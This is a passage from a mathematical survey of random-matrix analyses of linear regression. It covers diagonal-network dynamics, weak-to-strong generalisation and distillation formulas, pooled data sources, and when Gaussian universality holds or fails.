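Blake Woodworth and colleagues found this in 2020. For large w₀, J is close to x²/2 and training gives the minimum-norm interpolator. For small w₀, the sum is nearly proportional to the sum of |bᵢ|, which favours sparse solutions, with most weights near zero. If the true β is sparse, smaller starting weights give a lower test error.

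When every layer is trained, the fitted weights are not a linear function of the labels, so the resolvent does not help. *Precise Dynamics of Diagonal Linear Networks* (Nishiyama and Imaizumi, 2026) instead uses dynamical mean-field theory, a method from the physics of disordered systems. In the proportional limit with isotropic Gaussian inputs, this method replaces the p coupled weights with one representative weight, driven by a random force with memory. The statistics of the force depend on the training residuals, which depend on the weight, so the equations have to be solved together. The total test error at time t is the average squared distance between the representative weight and its true value, plus σ². The equations involve all pairs of times and generally have to be solved by computer, whereas the result for one-layer gradient flow was a single average over the Marchenko–Pastur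 law.

The equations show that better solutions take longer to reach. Without a penalty, the training loss approaches its final value exponentially, at a slower rate for smaller w₀. Much of the delay is an initial plateau whose length is proportional to ln(1/w₀). The weights then become active one after another.

A penalty on the squared lengths of u and v acts like a penalty on the sum of |bᵢ|. If w₀ is large, the network first behaves like an ordinary linear model and fits the labels quickly but generalises poorly. Much later, at about time 2 ln(w₀)/λ, it switches abruptly to a sparse solution with lower test error. This is a solvable version of grokking, the sudden improvement on new data that some networks show long after fitting their training set.

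Nishiyama and Imaizumi derive these equations heuristically. They prove the mean-field description only for a slightly modified network, in which entries of u² and v² above a large cap stop contributing to the output. The proof covers any inputs whose entries are independent and have light tails. The predictions closely match simulations with 500 features, a tenth of them relevant. The predicted final test errors also match those measured on gene-expression data with 100 samples and 200 features. The measured convergence rates deviate from the theory, but they still fall as the starting weights shrink.

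Dynamical mean-field theory can also follow fully connected networks through many steps of training, with inputs that need not be white. Bhandarkar and Hanin explain that they chose a single step because the theory describes the learned features only implicitly, through self-consistent equations for the kernels, and usually holds the training set fixed. The matrix produced by one step from initialisation can be analysed with the Marchenko–Pastur law, which gives them an explicit window for the gain.

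## What do the formulas say when labels come from another model or data from several sources?

In every case so far, the labels were the true target plus independent noise, and all the training samples came from one distribution. Developers also train models on other models' outputs and pool data from many sources. In the linear versions of these problems, the test error depends on two or more random sample covariances instead of one.

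### A student that learns from a teacher's labels

In weak-to-strong generalisation, a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels outperforms the weaker model. Collin Burns and colleagues demonstrated it in 2023 with language models. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a linear version. The teacher is ridge regression with penalty λ_t, fitted to n_t labelled samples, which gives weights β̂_t. It then labels n_s fresh inputs with its predictions. The student is ridge regression with penalty λ_s, fitted only to these inputs and labels. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the label noise is Gaussian, β is random, and n_t, n_s and p grow in proportion, with γ_t = p/n_t and γ_s = p/n_s.

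The student's labels are an exact linear function of its inputs, so its weights are

β̂_s = Sβ̂_t, where S = (Σ̂_s + λ_sI)⁻¹Σ̂_s

Here Σ̂_s is the sample covariance of the student's inputs. Along each of its eigenvectors, with eigenvalue s, the student shrinks the teacher's weights by the factor s/(s + λ_s). Its excess test error is

‖Sβ̂_t − β‖² = β̂_tᵀS²β̂_t − 2βᵀSβ̂_t + r²

Averaging over β and the noise turns the first two terms into traces of products, in which one factor depends only on Σ̂_s and the other only on the teacher's sample covariance Σ̂_t. The two sample covariances come from independent Gaussian inputs, so they are free, and the normalised trace of such a product tends to the product of the two traces. The student therefore enters the formula only through a₁ and a₂, the averages of s/(s + λ_s) and of its square. Let ℓ be the limit of ‖β̂_t‖² and c the limit of βᵀβ̂_t. Then

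teacher's excess error = ℓ − 2c + r²

student's excess error = a₂ℓ − 2a₁c + r²

Moniri and Hassani write the result with Stieltjes transforms. In terms of the effective ridges κ_t and κ_s of the two fits, the ingredients are

c = r²/(1 + κ_t) and ℓ = c + (σ²γ_t − r²λ_t)/((1 + κ_t)² − γ_t)

a₁ = 1/(1 + κ_s) and a₂ = 2a₁ − 1 + b, where b = κ_s²/((1 + κ_s)² − γ_s)

### When the student beats its teacher

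Suppose we multiply all the teacher's predictions by a number h. The error becomes h²ℓ − 2hc + r², which is smallest at h = c/ℓ. If the teacher uses its best penalty, σ²γ_t/r², then ℓ = c and no rescaling helps. With a smaller penalty, ℓ exceeds c, so the teacher's weights are too long and shrinking them reduces the error. The student shrinks them, but unevenly, along directions that have nothing to do with the teacher's mistakes. The difference between the two errors shows both effects:

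student − teacher = bc − (1 − a₂)(ℓ − c)

A teacher with its best penalty or a larger one therefore always has lower error than its student. If the teacher's penalty is too small and the student has more samples than features, some student penalty λ_s gives the student lower error than the teacher, because for small λ_s the reduction in error is proportional to λ_s and the increase is proportional to λ_s².

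A student with fewer samples than features loses part of the teacher's weights whatever its penalty. It can win only if

(σ²γ_t/r² − λ_t)/√((1 + γ_t + λ_t)² − 4γ_t) > 1/(4γ_s − 1 − 4√(γ_s² − γ_s))

The printed theorem has this inequality reversed and a different sign before the last root. The version here follows from the error formula. In one simulated case, with 500 features, 2,000 teacher samples, 416 student samples and σ² = 4, the teacher's best penalty is 1, and the student can outperform the teacher only if the teacher's penalty is below about 0.33.

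The table uses γ_t = γ_s = 0.5, r² = σ² = 1 and λ_s = 0.2, so the teacher's best penalty is 0.5. The last column is for a distillation method that combines both models' predictions.

| Teacher's penalty | Teacher's excess error | Student's excess error | Best combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.679 | 0.643 |
| 0.2 | 0.484 | 0.450 | 0.443 |
| 0.5 | 0.414 | 0.463 | 0.414 |
| 1 | 0.455 | 0.535 | 0.431 |

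Moniri and Hassani ran simulations with 500 features over a grid of penalties, averaging ten trials per setting. The formula closely matched the simulated difference between student and teacher. The student also inherits the teacher's double descent, so if the teacher has no penalty, the student's error peaks where the teacher has as many samples as features.

### A student with better features

The second mechanism works even with a perfectly tuned teacher. Suppose pre-training has already given the student a direction g whose cosine with β is ζ, and that the student's ridge penalty ignores the component of its weights along g. Moniri and Hassani find that this lowers the student's excess error by

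ζ²c[2(1 − a₁)(1 − c/r²) + bc/r²]

For the tuned teacher in the table, the student's error falls by 0.147ζ². It is below the teacher's 0.414 when ζ is above 0.58, and reaches 0.369 at ζ = 0.8. With a smaller student penalty, a weaker alignment is enough, but the gain is also smaller. The improvement comes from information about β that the teacher lacked.

### Students without a penalty, and wider students

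An unpenalised student with at least as many samples as features copies the teacher exactly. With fewer samples, it keeps only the part of the teacher's weights in the span of its inputs. For isotropic features, this helps only if the teacher is worse than predicting zero. With correlated features, the student mostly drops low-variance directions, which may hold more of the teacher's noise than of its signal. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyse this case for power-law eigenvalues k^(−α). If α is at most 2, the student outperforms the teacher at every sample size n_s below the number of features p. If α is larger, it does so only in a limited range of n_s, which splits in two for some noise levels. They also study students with more random features than the teacher, where the smaller of the student's width and its number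 of samples determines how much of the teacher's error the student filters out.

A wider random-feature student can improve on its teacher by much more than a constant factor. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, find that the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so a teacher error of 0.01 would correspond to a student error of order 0.0001. Their derivation assumes Gaussian universality, and the result holds for ReLU features, an optimally trained teacher, a student trained by gradient flow and stopped at a suitable time, and a target made of polynomials of a single degree on the sphere. For other stopping times, or for targets of several degrees, the gain can be smaller or vanish. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026)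 contains a related result for ridge regression on random features, where the student's error can fall at a faster rate than the teacher's, which is impossible in linear regression without a penalty.

### Distillation with a weighted average

Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression*, consider someone who can query a trained ridge model but no longer has its training data. They train a student as above and then predict with

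(1 − ξ) × teacher + ξ × student

The weight ξ can be any real number. The error is a quadratic in ξ, so its minimum is explicit. Let R be the teacher's error, C the average product of the teacher's and the student's errors, and D the average squared difference between their predictions. The best combination has error

R − (R − C)²/D

The combination is never worse than the teacher, and it is strictly better unless R = C. Dang and colleagues give exact limits for R, C and D for any fixed β and any covariance Σ with eigenvalues between fixed positive bounds. The features are Σ^½z, where z has independent entries with finite moments of order slightly above four, and the labels must also have finite moments of that order. The fresh inputs may have a different covariance with the same eigenvectors. For all but finitely many teacher penalties, the combination beats the teacher at all but finitely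 many student penalties.

For isotropic features, the only exception is the teacher's best penalty, and the excess error becomes

(ℓ − 2c + r²) − (1 − v_s)(ℓ − c)²/ℓ, where v_s = γ_s/(1 + κ_s)²

The fraction (ℓ − c)²/ℓ is exactly the gain from optimally rescaling the teacher. The combination achieves only a share 1 − v_s of this gain, so with isotropic features, rescaling the teacher directly would do better and needs no student. With correlated features, the student can reshape the teacher's weights as well as rescale them, and the combination can usually improve even on a tuned teacher.

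The rescaling view also explains why more unlabelled data can increase the error. With λ_s fixed, v_s is largest at γ_s = 1 + λ_s. In the table's second row, the combination has an error of 0.436 when the student has one sample per five features, 0.450 at the worst sample size and 0.443 with two samples per feature. A student with almost no data predicts nearly zero, so averaging it with the teacher roughly rescales the teacher's prediction. Even with unlimited unlabelled data, the error is 0.426, compared with 0.414 for ridge regression with the best penalty on the original labels. When the teacher's penalty is too large, as in the table's last row, the best ξ is −0.94, which moves the prediction away from the student's.

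Choosing ξ requires some true labels. If the labels equalled the teacher's predictions plus noise, the best ξ would be 0, and if they equalled the student's predictions plus noise, it would be 1. The unlabelled inputs and the teacher's outputs are the same in both cases. A small labelled calibration set is enough, and its size does not have to grow with p because it is only used to estimate three averages.

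The formulas matched simulations with 200 correlated features and 400 samples for each model. On a 280-feature data set for predicting feedback on blog posts, the best combination beat both the teacher and the student, even when the fresh inputs were isotropic Gaussian noise. Dang and colleagues also trained linear classifiers on frozen image features with 20% of the teacher's labels corrupted, a setting the regression theorem doesn't cover. On CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the best accuracy over the penalties they tried was 57.7% for the teacher, 57.3% for the student and 59.0% for the combination.

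### Pooling data from two sources

*When do data mixtures improve scaling laws?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies when a second data source makes the error fall faster with sample size. The target source, which also supplies the test inputs, has n samples with covariance Σ₁. The auxiliary source has n₂ samples with covariance Σ₂. Both follow the same β, but their Gaussian noise can differ in strength. Ridge regression fits b by minimising the sum of squared errors over all samples plus Λ‖b‖².

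The effective ridge now becomes a pair of effective sample sizes μ₁ and μ₂, with n₁ = n:

μᵢ = nᵢ/(1 + Tr(ΣᵢG)), where G = (μ₁Σ₁ + μ₂Σ₂ + ΛI)⁻¹

With a single source, Λ/μ is the κ of the earlier sections. Removing one sample, as before, now gives a separate factor for each source. Wu and colleagues prove the resulting error formula assuming that Σ₁ and Σ₂ have the same eigenvectors and that quadratic forms in the inputs concentrate around their averages. The second assumption holds for independent features with light tails.

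For the rates, they take eigenvalues k^(−α₁) for the target source and k^(−α₂) for the auxiliary one, with both exponents above 1, and n₂ = n^g. Let the target's signal variance fall like k^(−1−δ), as before, and let Δ = α₁ − α₂. A positive Δ means that the auxiliary inputs vary more in the directions that are weak in the target source. Learning direction k adds an error of about

1/(n + n₂k^Δ)

and leaving out all the directions beyond k = m costs about m^(−δ). The auxiliary samples contribute more than the target samples beyond k = (n/n₂)^(1/Δ). If Δ is above 1, the costs beyond this point have a finite sum, so the fit can learn all the remaining directions for about the price of the first (n/n₂)^(1/Δ). The error then falls like n^(−(Δ−1+g)/Δ).

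In their worst-case analysis over targets, pooling improves the exponent over both single sources exactly when Δ > 1 and

1 − Δ/(1 + δ) < g < 1

For example, if α₁ = 3.2, α₂ = 1.2 and βₖ = k^(−0.6), then Δ = 2 and δ = 3.4. With g = 0.8, the exponent is 0.77 for the target source alone, 0.80 for the auxiliary source alone and 0.90 for both. Cutting the error tenfold takes about 20 times as many target samples without the auxiliary data, and about 13 times as many if the auxiliary data grow along with them.

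If g is below 0.55 in this example, the auxiliary samples dominate only in directions that could not be learned from the target samples anyway, and the rate stays at 0.77. If Δ is at most 1, the last directions learned account for most of the error, and pooling does no better than the better single source. If g is at least 1, the auxiliary source alone achieves the pooled rate. At equal sample sizes it does better than the target source, with an exponent of 1 compared with 0.77, because its inputs vary more in the directions that are hard to learn.

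Ridge regression with the best penalty reaches the optimal rate throughout the window. It can also gain outside the window when the target is so concentrated in the strong directions that ridge is not optimal on a single source.

Simulations with 512 Gaussian features matched both the error formula and the rates. The formula also predicted the error well on image features from pretrained networks, whose covariances need not share eigenvectors. In that test, though, Wu and colleagues generated the labels from a linear rule.

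### What carries over to language models

Burns and colleagues trained a GPT-4-level model on labels from a GPT-2-level model, and it recovered a substantial part of the performance gap between them. The linear results show that a student can beat its teacher without knowing anything the teacher does not. In the first mechanism, both models have the same features, and the student only corrects its teacher's penalty, which was too small. When a student language model beats its teacher, the gain is therefore weak evidence of hidden knowledge in the student unless the experimenter has tuned the teacher's regularisation first.

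Linear theory cannot establish which mechanism operates in a language model or how large the gain should be. It keeps the features fixed, whereas Burns and colleagues got substantially larger gains from training the whole student than from training only its last layer. Moniri and Hassani analyse one nonlinear case, in which the teacher learns an easy direction and a pre-trained student has already learned a hard one. After one gradient step on the teacher's labels, the student's weights align with both directions, but the theorem doesn't give a test error. The isotropic formulas also assume that the teacher's mistakes point in random directions. A human supervisor's mistakes might lie in the directions that a student learns most easily, and the student would then reproduce them.

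Some of these curve shapes also appear in large-scale experiments. Zeinalpour and Najafi cite a large study of language-model distillation by Dan Busbridge and colleagues, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually made the student overfit to its teacher. Linear theory predicts a limit on how many teacher labels are useful, but nobody has derived that limit for a real model.

Wu and colleagues tested their mixture result on a GPT-2-style model with 81.5 million parameters. The target data was about 4 to 20 million tokens of text from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, and the auxiliary data came from six other kinds of text. Test loss fell faster with pooled data than with either source alone when the auxiliary data grew with exponent g = 1.25, but pooling gave no noticeable improvement at 0.75 or 1.75. The linear theory also predicts that pooling helps only in an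 intermediate window of g, but that window always ends at g = 1, below the 1.25 seen here. The target data grew only fivefold, which is a short range for estimating an exponent.

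## Which steps need Gaussian or isotropic data, and what fails without them?

Isotropy and Gaussianity are separate assumptions, one about the covariance of the inputs and the other about the shape of their distribution. Most of the formulas need at most one of them. If the inputs aren't isotropic, the error changes, but the general formula in Σ and β still gives it exactly. The limiting error often stays the same when the inputs aren't Gaussian. When it does change, no formula in Σ and β alone can be right, because Gaussian and non-Gaussian inputs with the same covariance then have different errors.

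### What each derivation uses

| Result | Needs Σ = I? | What it needs from the inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Bias and variance as formulas in Σ̂ | No | Nothing |
| Least-squares error σ²γ/(1 − γ) | No | Quadratic forms close to their averages |
| Interpolator's bias r²(1 − 1/γ) | Yes | Rotation symmetry or independent entries |
| Best penalty σ²γ/r² | Yes, unless β has a random direction | Nothing if β has a random direction |
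| Effective ridge and general error formula | No | x = Σ^½z, with independent entries in z |
| Omitted features act as label noise | No | Omitted part independent of the included features |
| Gradient-flow error as one average over eigenvalues | Yes | Rotation symmetry, or a random β |
| Frozen linear layers | No | Frozen weights free of the data |
| Closed student–teacher formulas | Yes | Two sample covariances free of each other |
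| Min-max theorem and message passing | No | Gaussian entries |

Every row except the last also needs squared loss, because the fitted weights are linear in the labels only under that loss. The target must also be linear, with noise that does not depend on the inputs. A nonlinear target leaves a remainder that is uncorrelated with the features but can still depend on them, and the variance formula treats that remainder as independent noise. Omitting features can cause the same problem. If all the features are jointly Gaussian, the part of the omitted features that the included ones cannot predict linearly is independent of them, because uncorrelated jointly Gaussian variables are independent. For other correlated features, treating that part as independent noise is an approximation.

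The closed formulas for a network's training path need whitened inputs, whose sample covariance is exactly the identity, which is a stronger condition than isotropy. The finding that one gradient step on a network cannot improve on tuned ridge regression depends on isotropy, and it fails once the covariance has a spike aligned with the target.

### Why the entries need not be Gaussian

The derivation that removes one sample needs only that xᵀAx is close to Tr(A), for an isotropic input x and a matrix A independent of it. If the entries of x are independent, with mean zero, variance one and fourth moment k, then xᵀAx has mean Tr(A) and variance

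2 Tr(A²) + (k − 3) Σᵢ Aᵢᵢ²

When A has bounded eigenvalues, both terms are at most of order p, so the typical deviation is of order √p, while Tr(A) is of order p. The distribution matters only through k, and its effect relative to Tr(A) vanishes as p grows. With 1,000 Gaussian features (k = 3), the squared length of an input has mean 1,000 and standard deviation about 45. If each feature is instead +1 or −1 (k = 1), the squared length is exactly 1,000.

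This condition is also close to necessary. Yaskov proved that the eigenvalues of the sample covariance follow the Marchenko–Pastur law if and only if xᵀQx/p is close to Tr(Q)/p for a fresh input x and every λ > 0, where Q is the resolvent. Deriving the error requires slightly more than this law, because the smallest eigenvalue must stay away from zero and the bias depends on a direction as well as on the eigenvalues. For independent entries, Hastie and colleagues derive the whole isotropic curve assuming slightly more than four finite moments.

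The quadratic forms concentrate even when the features depend on one another, provided the data satisfy a Poincaré inequality with a constant that does not grow with p. This inequality bounds the variance of every smooth function of the data by the constant times the function's average squared gradient. The condition holds for data x = Φ(z), where z is Gaussian and Φ stretches distances by at most a fixed factor, however complicated Φ is.

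A second argument, which goes back to Lindeberg's proof of the central limit theorem, replaces the data directly. We swap the np entries of X for Gaussian ones, one at a time, and expand a quantity such as (1/p)Tr(Σ̂ + λI)⁻¹ in powers of the entry being swapped. The constant, linear and quadratic terms have the same average before and after the swap, because the entry is independent of all the others and the old and new entries have the same mean and variance. Only the cubic remainder can differ. The entry appears divided by √n, which gives a factor of n^(−3/2), and averaging over p eigenvalues gives another factor of 1/n, so each swap changes the result by about n^(−5/2). There are about n² swaps, so the total change is at most of order 1/√n.

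Han and Shen (2022), in *Universality of regularized regression estimators in high dimensions*, apply this argument to the minimum of the training loss itself. The argument then covers estimators that have no formula, such as the Lasso, which penalises the sum of the |bᵢ|. It also requires that no fitted weight be much larger than the rest, because an entry multiplied by a huge weight is not a small perturbation. Han and Shen verify this condition for ridge regression, the Lasso and robust regression, which uses losses such as absolute error. Results proved for these estimators by comparing minimum losses through the Gaussian min-max theorem therefore also hold for independent non-Gaussian entries. For robust regression with a ridge penalty, the entries need slightly more than six finite moments, and the label noise need not have any.

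Simulations suggest that the moment conditions are stricter than necessary. Han and Shen simulated 1,200 samples with 1,500 features, drawing the features and the label noise from Student t-distributions, whose moments are finite only for orders below the number of degrees of freedom. At 3.5 degrees of freedom the fourth moment is infinite, yet the errors of ridge and the Lasso still followed the Gaussian curve. The agreement broke down gradually as the degrees of freedom fell to 2.5, and they conjecture a threshold near 3.

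Heavy tails do less harm to least squares than one might expect, because very large inputs mostly create large eigenvalues, which add almost nothing to the sum of 1/s. A small eigenvalue occurs only when nearly all the samples are small along the same direction. Mourtada (2019), in *Exact minimax risk for linear least squares*, notes that controlling the smallest eigenvalue requires much weaker tail assumptions than controlling the largest.

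### The same covariance, a different error

Approximating xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ by Tr(Qᵢ) requires more than uncorrelated entries. For example, let x = √τ z, where z is isotropic Gaussian and τ is 0.2 or 1.8 with equal probability, drawn separately for each sample. The average of τ is 1, so the covariance is still the identity. But with 1,000 features, the squared length of an input is about 200 or 1,800, and xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ is close to τᵢ Tr(Qᵢ) instead of Tr(Qᵢ).

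The rest of the derivation still works if tᵢ = xᵢᵀQᵢxᵢ/n tends to γτᵢm, where m is the average of 1/(s + λ) as before. The trace identity p = Σᵢ tᵢ/(1 + tᵢ) + λ Tr(Q), divided by p, becomes

1 = E[τm/(1 + γτm)] + λm

where the average is over τ. With fewer features than samples and no penalty, m tends to e, the average of 1/s, and

1 = E[τe/(1 + γτe)]

At γ = 0.5 the solution is e = 10/3. The fraction is then 1/2 for τ = 0.2 and 3/2 for τ = 1.8, which average to 1. The least-squares error is σ²γe = 5σ²/3, compared with σ² for Gaussian inputs, where e = 2.

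Above the threshold, the bias is still r²(1 − 1/γ), because rescaling the inputs does not change the space they span. Fitting the noise in the label of an input scaled by √τ requires weights 1/√τ times as large, so the variance is multiplied by the average of 1/τ, which is 25/9. The table gives the excess test error for r² = 5 and σ² = 1, as in the earlier examples.

| γ = p/n | Gaussian, no penalty | Random scale, no penalty | Gaussian, best ridge | Random scale, best ridge |
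|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.67 | 0.74 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 23.3 | 1.59 | 2.02 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 12.1 | 2.24 | 2.65 |
| 2 | 3.5 | 5.28 | 3.11 | 3.42 |
| 10 | 4.61 | 4.81 | 4.59 | 4.66 |

At γ = 2, the interpolator now does worse than predicting zero. The best penalty is still σ²γ/r², because its derivation holds for any set of sample eigenvalues. The penalty also makes the result much less sensitive to the scales.

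Leverage gives an independent check. Mourtada proves that the average error of least squares is exactly σ² times the average of ℓ/(1 − ℓ), where ℓ is the leverage that a new input would have if it joined the training set. In the example at γ = 0.5, the short inputs have leverage 1/4 and the long ones 3/4, so ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is 1/3 and 3 respectively. The average is 5/3, as before.

The same identity shows that uneven leverages can only raise the error, because the average leverage is p/(n + 1) for every input distribution and ℓ/(1 − ℓ) is convex. Mourtada deduces that the average error is at least σ²p/(n − p + 1) for independent samples from any distribution. With 100 samples and 50 features, this bound is 0.98σ², and Gaussian inputs give 1.02σ². Gaussian inputs are therefore almost the easiest case for least squares below the threshold, and no other distribution has a limiting error lower than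 σ²γ/(1 − γ).

There is no matching upper bound. For any factor L, Han and Shen construct inputs with identity covariance whose average least-squares error is at least L times the Gaussian one. Almost all of these inputs are very short and a rare few are very long, so a training set has a fair chance of containing only short ones. They also simulated a cruder version for ridge and the Lasso, in which half of the samples have their inputs scaled to zero and so carry no information about β. The errors of both methods clearly differed from the Gaussian curve.

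For correlated features with random scales, the deterministic equivalent keeps its form, (κ/λ)(Σ + κI)⁻¹, but the effective ridge changes. Let t = Tr(ΣQ)/n. Removing one sample now gives

κ = λ/E[τ/(1 + τt)]

which reduces to the earlier λ(1 + t) when τ is always 1. *Distributed linear regression by averaging* (2018) states a general equivalent for data of this type, x = √τ Σ^½z, assuming that the entries of z are independent with slightly more than eight moments. The distribution of z still does not matter here. According to *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* (2024), Noureddine El Karoui showed this for both the spectrum and the error of ridge regression, which depend on the scale but not on the distribution of the underlying entries.

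The example also separates two properties of Gaussian inputs: rotation symmetry and concentration of quadratic forms. Randomly scaled Gaussian inputs keep the symmetry, so the eigenvectors of their sample covariance still point in random directions and the rules for free matrices still apply, but with a different spectrum. Inputs with entries of +1 and −1 lack the symmetry, but their quadratic forms concentrate, and their limiting error is the same as for Gaussian inputs.

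### The error and the score

So far, universality has meant that the test error does not depend on the shape of the input distribution. A stronger property concerns the score, the prediction xᵀβ̂ on a new input. *Characterization of Gaussian Universality Breakdown in High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Minimization* distinguishes the two, and shows that for ridge regression with a linear target the first can hold while the second fails. The score behaves like

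xᵀμ + az

where μ is the fitted weight vector averaged over training sets, z is an independent standard Gaussian, and a measures how much the fit varies between training sets. The second term is always Gaussian. The first is Gaussian only if the projection of the inputs on μ is.

If the features are +1 or −1 and β points along a single feature, the distribution of the score has two peaks, one for each value of that feature. The squared test error depends only on the variances of the two terms, so it is the same as for Gaussian features.

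With squared loss, averages over samples need only second moments because of the leave-one-out rule behind cross-validation. When a sample joins the fit, its left-out residual u shrinks to u/(1 + t), with nearly the same t for every sample, so the sample's influence on the fit is linear in u. Absolute loss instead moves the residual towards zero by at most a fixed amount, stopping if it reaches zero. How many residuals reach zero depends on the whole distribution of u, and therefore on the shape of the score's distribution.

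One experiment in the paper uses 30 independent features with bimodal distributions, 50 samples, a ridge penalty, and a loss that mixes squared and absolute error. With squared loss alone, replacing the features with Gaussian ones of the same mean and covariance gives the correct test error, even though the scores are visibly non-Gaussian. When the loss includes absolute error, the Gaussian prediction is wrong, but a corrected prediction that keeps the true distribution of xᵀμ matches the simulations.

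This failure is consistent with Han and Shen's theorem, which covers absolute loss with independent non-Gaussian entries. Their limiting formula takes the true weights as independent draws from one distribution, so the signal is spread over many features. The score is then a sum of many small terms, and the central limit theorem makes it Gaussian. The failure occurs only when a few features dominate the score.

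The correction relies on a conjectured extension of the min-max theorem to non-Gaussian data. Zhang, Louart and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic One-Sample Surrogate for Non-Gaussian ERM with General Convex Regularization*, prove a score formula of the same form without that conjecture. They assume that the features and labels jointly satisfy a Poincaré inequality, and they allow the features to depend on one another. Their method replaces the n training samples with a single Gaussian vector and keeps the original penalty. A few constants calculated from the true joint distribution of features and labels link the two problems. The theorem covers logistic loss with the Lasso or with strongly convex penalties. It excludes squared loss, whose slope is unbounded, but resolvent methods already handle that case.

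### Classes, clusters and quadratic features

The classification error is the probability that the score has the wrong sign, so it depends directly on the score's distribution. *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures* studies inputs that are sums of many factors, a few of which differ between the two classes. It shows that Gaussian universality can fail even when all the quadratic forms concentrate.

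For example, suppose the score is the true class, +1 or −1, plus noise of variance 1. If the noise is Gaussian, 16% of the predictions are wrong. If instead 90% of the noise variance comes from one informative factor that takes the values +1 and −1, and the rest is Gaussian, 22% are wrong. The score's mean and variance within each class are unchanged, and so is the squared error.

Such data can be handled by keeping the informative factors as they are and treating only the rest as Gaussian. Clustered data can be handled similarly, with one Gaussian for each cluster. Zhang and colleagues point out that a mixture can reproduce any score distribution this way but may need many components, while the theory they compare with keeps the number of clusters fixed as n and p grow. The Gaussian replacement still works when the clusters carry no information about the labels. *When does Gaussian equivalence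 fail and how to fix it* (Wen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) lists Gaussian mixtures with random labels among the cases where others have proved the replacement valid.

Wen and colleagues study random features. When the width N and the number of samples n grow in proportion to the input dimension p, nonlinear units can safely be replaced by linear ones plus noise. Wen and colleagues instead let N and n grow like p², so that the network can learn quadratic terms. A predictor built from all the products xᵢxⱼ is a quadratic form xᵀBx, and training recovers part of the target's matrix B plus a scattered remainder. If the target depends on a single direction u, the learned part contributes a multiple of (uᵀx)² to the score, which is skewed because it is the square of one Gaussian variable. If the target's matrix has no dominant direction, the learned part contributes a sum of many small terms, which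 is Gaussian.

They compared two such targets, which have the same Gaussian equivalent, using ReLU units with p = 50 and 1,250 samples. They trained with either squared or hinge loss and measured test performance by either squared error or the fraction of wrong signs. For the target without a dominant direction, the Gaussian prediction was right in all four combinations. For the single-direction target, it was right only when both the training loss and the test measure were squared. To correct the prediction, Wen and colleagues add one non-Gaussian feature, the centred square of uᵀx, to an otherwise Gaussian model. They prove that this model gives the correct limits for training and test error, for a large class of losses and targets, when N and n grow like p². The model is still simple enough for the min-max theorem to apply.

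### Inputs with few dimensions

The assumption fails even for squared loss when kernel methods are applied to low-dimensional inputs. All the features are then functions of a few numbers, so there are few independent entries whose fluctuations could cancel.

In one dimension, the variance from fitting noise can be calculated by hand. Suppose the inputs are n random points on a circle of length one, and the penalty on a function f is the integral of f² plus the integral of its squared slope. This penalty corresponds to sine and cosine features whose eigenvalues fall like k⁻² with frequency k. The minimum-norm interpolator is the function with the smallest penalty that passes through all the labels, and when the points are dense it is nearly a straight line between neighbours. Suppose the labels are pure noise with variance σ², and two neighbouring points have labels ε₁ and ε₂. At a fraction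 h of the way from the first point to the second, the prediction is about (1 − h)ε₁ + hε₂, which has variance σ²[(1 − h)² + h²]. A random test point is equally likely to fall anywhere in its gap, so the average variance is about 2σ²/3.

Gaussian features with the same eigenvalues give σ²(α − 1) = σ² at α = 2, which is 50% larger than the true value, however many samples there are. The error again comes from the quadratic form λxᵀQx, which becomes the squared distance from a new feature vector to the span of the training ones as the penalty goes to zero. In one dimension this distance is tiny near a training point and largest in the middle of a wide gap, whereas in high dimension new inputs are all about equally far from the training set.

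Adding data reduces neither value, so here too only a penalty removes the plateau. Hastie and colleagues likewise remark that kernel methods in low dimension need positive regularisation to do well, whereas interpolation is nearly optimal in some high-dimensional settings.

### Designs with a chosen spectrum

In signal processing, the engineer often chooses the matrix X, and its rows need not be independent samples. Gerbelot, Abbara and Krzakala (2020), in *Asymptotic errors for convex penalized linear regression beyond Gaussian matrices*, keep only the rotation symmetry of Gaussian data. Their matrices have uniformly random left and right singular vectors, and their singular values can have any limiting distribution. They prove a formula for the squared error of the fitted weights, which equals the excess test error when test inputs are isotropic. The formula depends on the spectrum through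 its R-transform and covers every convex penalty that acts on each weight separately. Previously, it had only been derived by a replica calculation. The proof follows an approximate message-passing algorithm adapted to such matrices.

The simplest member of the family has all its nonzero singular values equal. Below the threshold γ = 1, Σ̂ is then the identity and the least-squares error is σ²γ, the classical value. Above it, the error is r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/γ. Both expressions give σ² at γ = 1, so there is no peak. Mourtada's lower bound does not apply because the rows are perpendicular, so they are not independent samples.

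With other spectra, the peak can occur anywhere. Gerbelot and colleagues draw the singular values uniformly from an interval whose lower end reaches zero at one chosen value of n/p, and the error peaks there. Adding several such distributions gives several peaks. In their simulations with 250 weights, the error under a small Lasso penalty follows the double-descent curve that the formula predicts, and a larger penalty removes the peak. Double descent therefore occurs at γ = 1 because of how the small eigenvalues are distributed when samples are independent, and the parameter count alone is not enough to locate the peak.

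### Rare large errors

The limits describe a typical training set. Zhu and Lu (2026), in *High-Dimensional Interpolators Can Be Fragile*, ask how often a training set is much worse than typical, for isotropic features and weights with a random direction. Without a penalty, and at fixed n and p, the probability that the variance term exceeds a large value x falls only like

x^(−(|p − n| + 1)/2)

With 100 samples and 102 features the tail exponent is 1.5, so an error ten times as large is only about 32 times as rare. When p and n differ by at most one, the exponent is at most 1, so the average error is infinite.

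A single eigenvalue is responsible. If it is of order 1/n, it adds a constant amount to the variance while the rest of the spectrum looks normal. In the proportional limit, Zhu and Lu show that the probability of exceeding the typical error by any fixed amount is about

exp(−½|1 − γ| n ln n)

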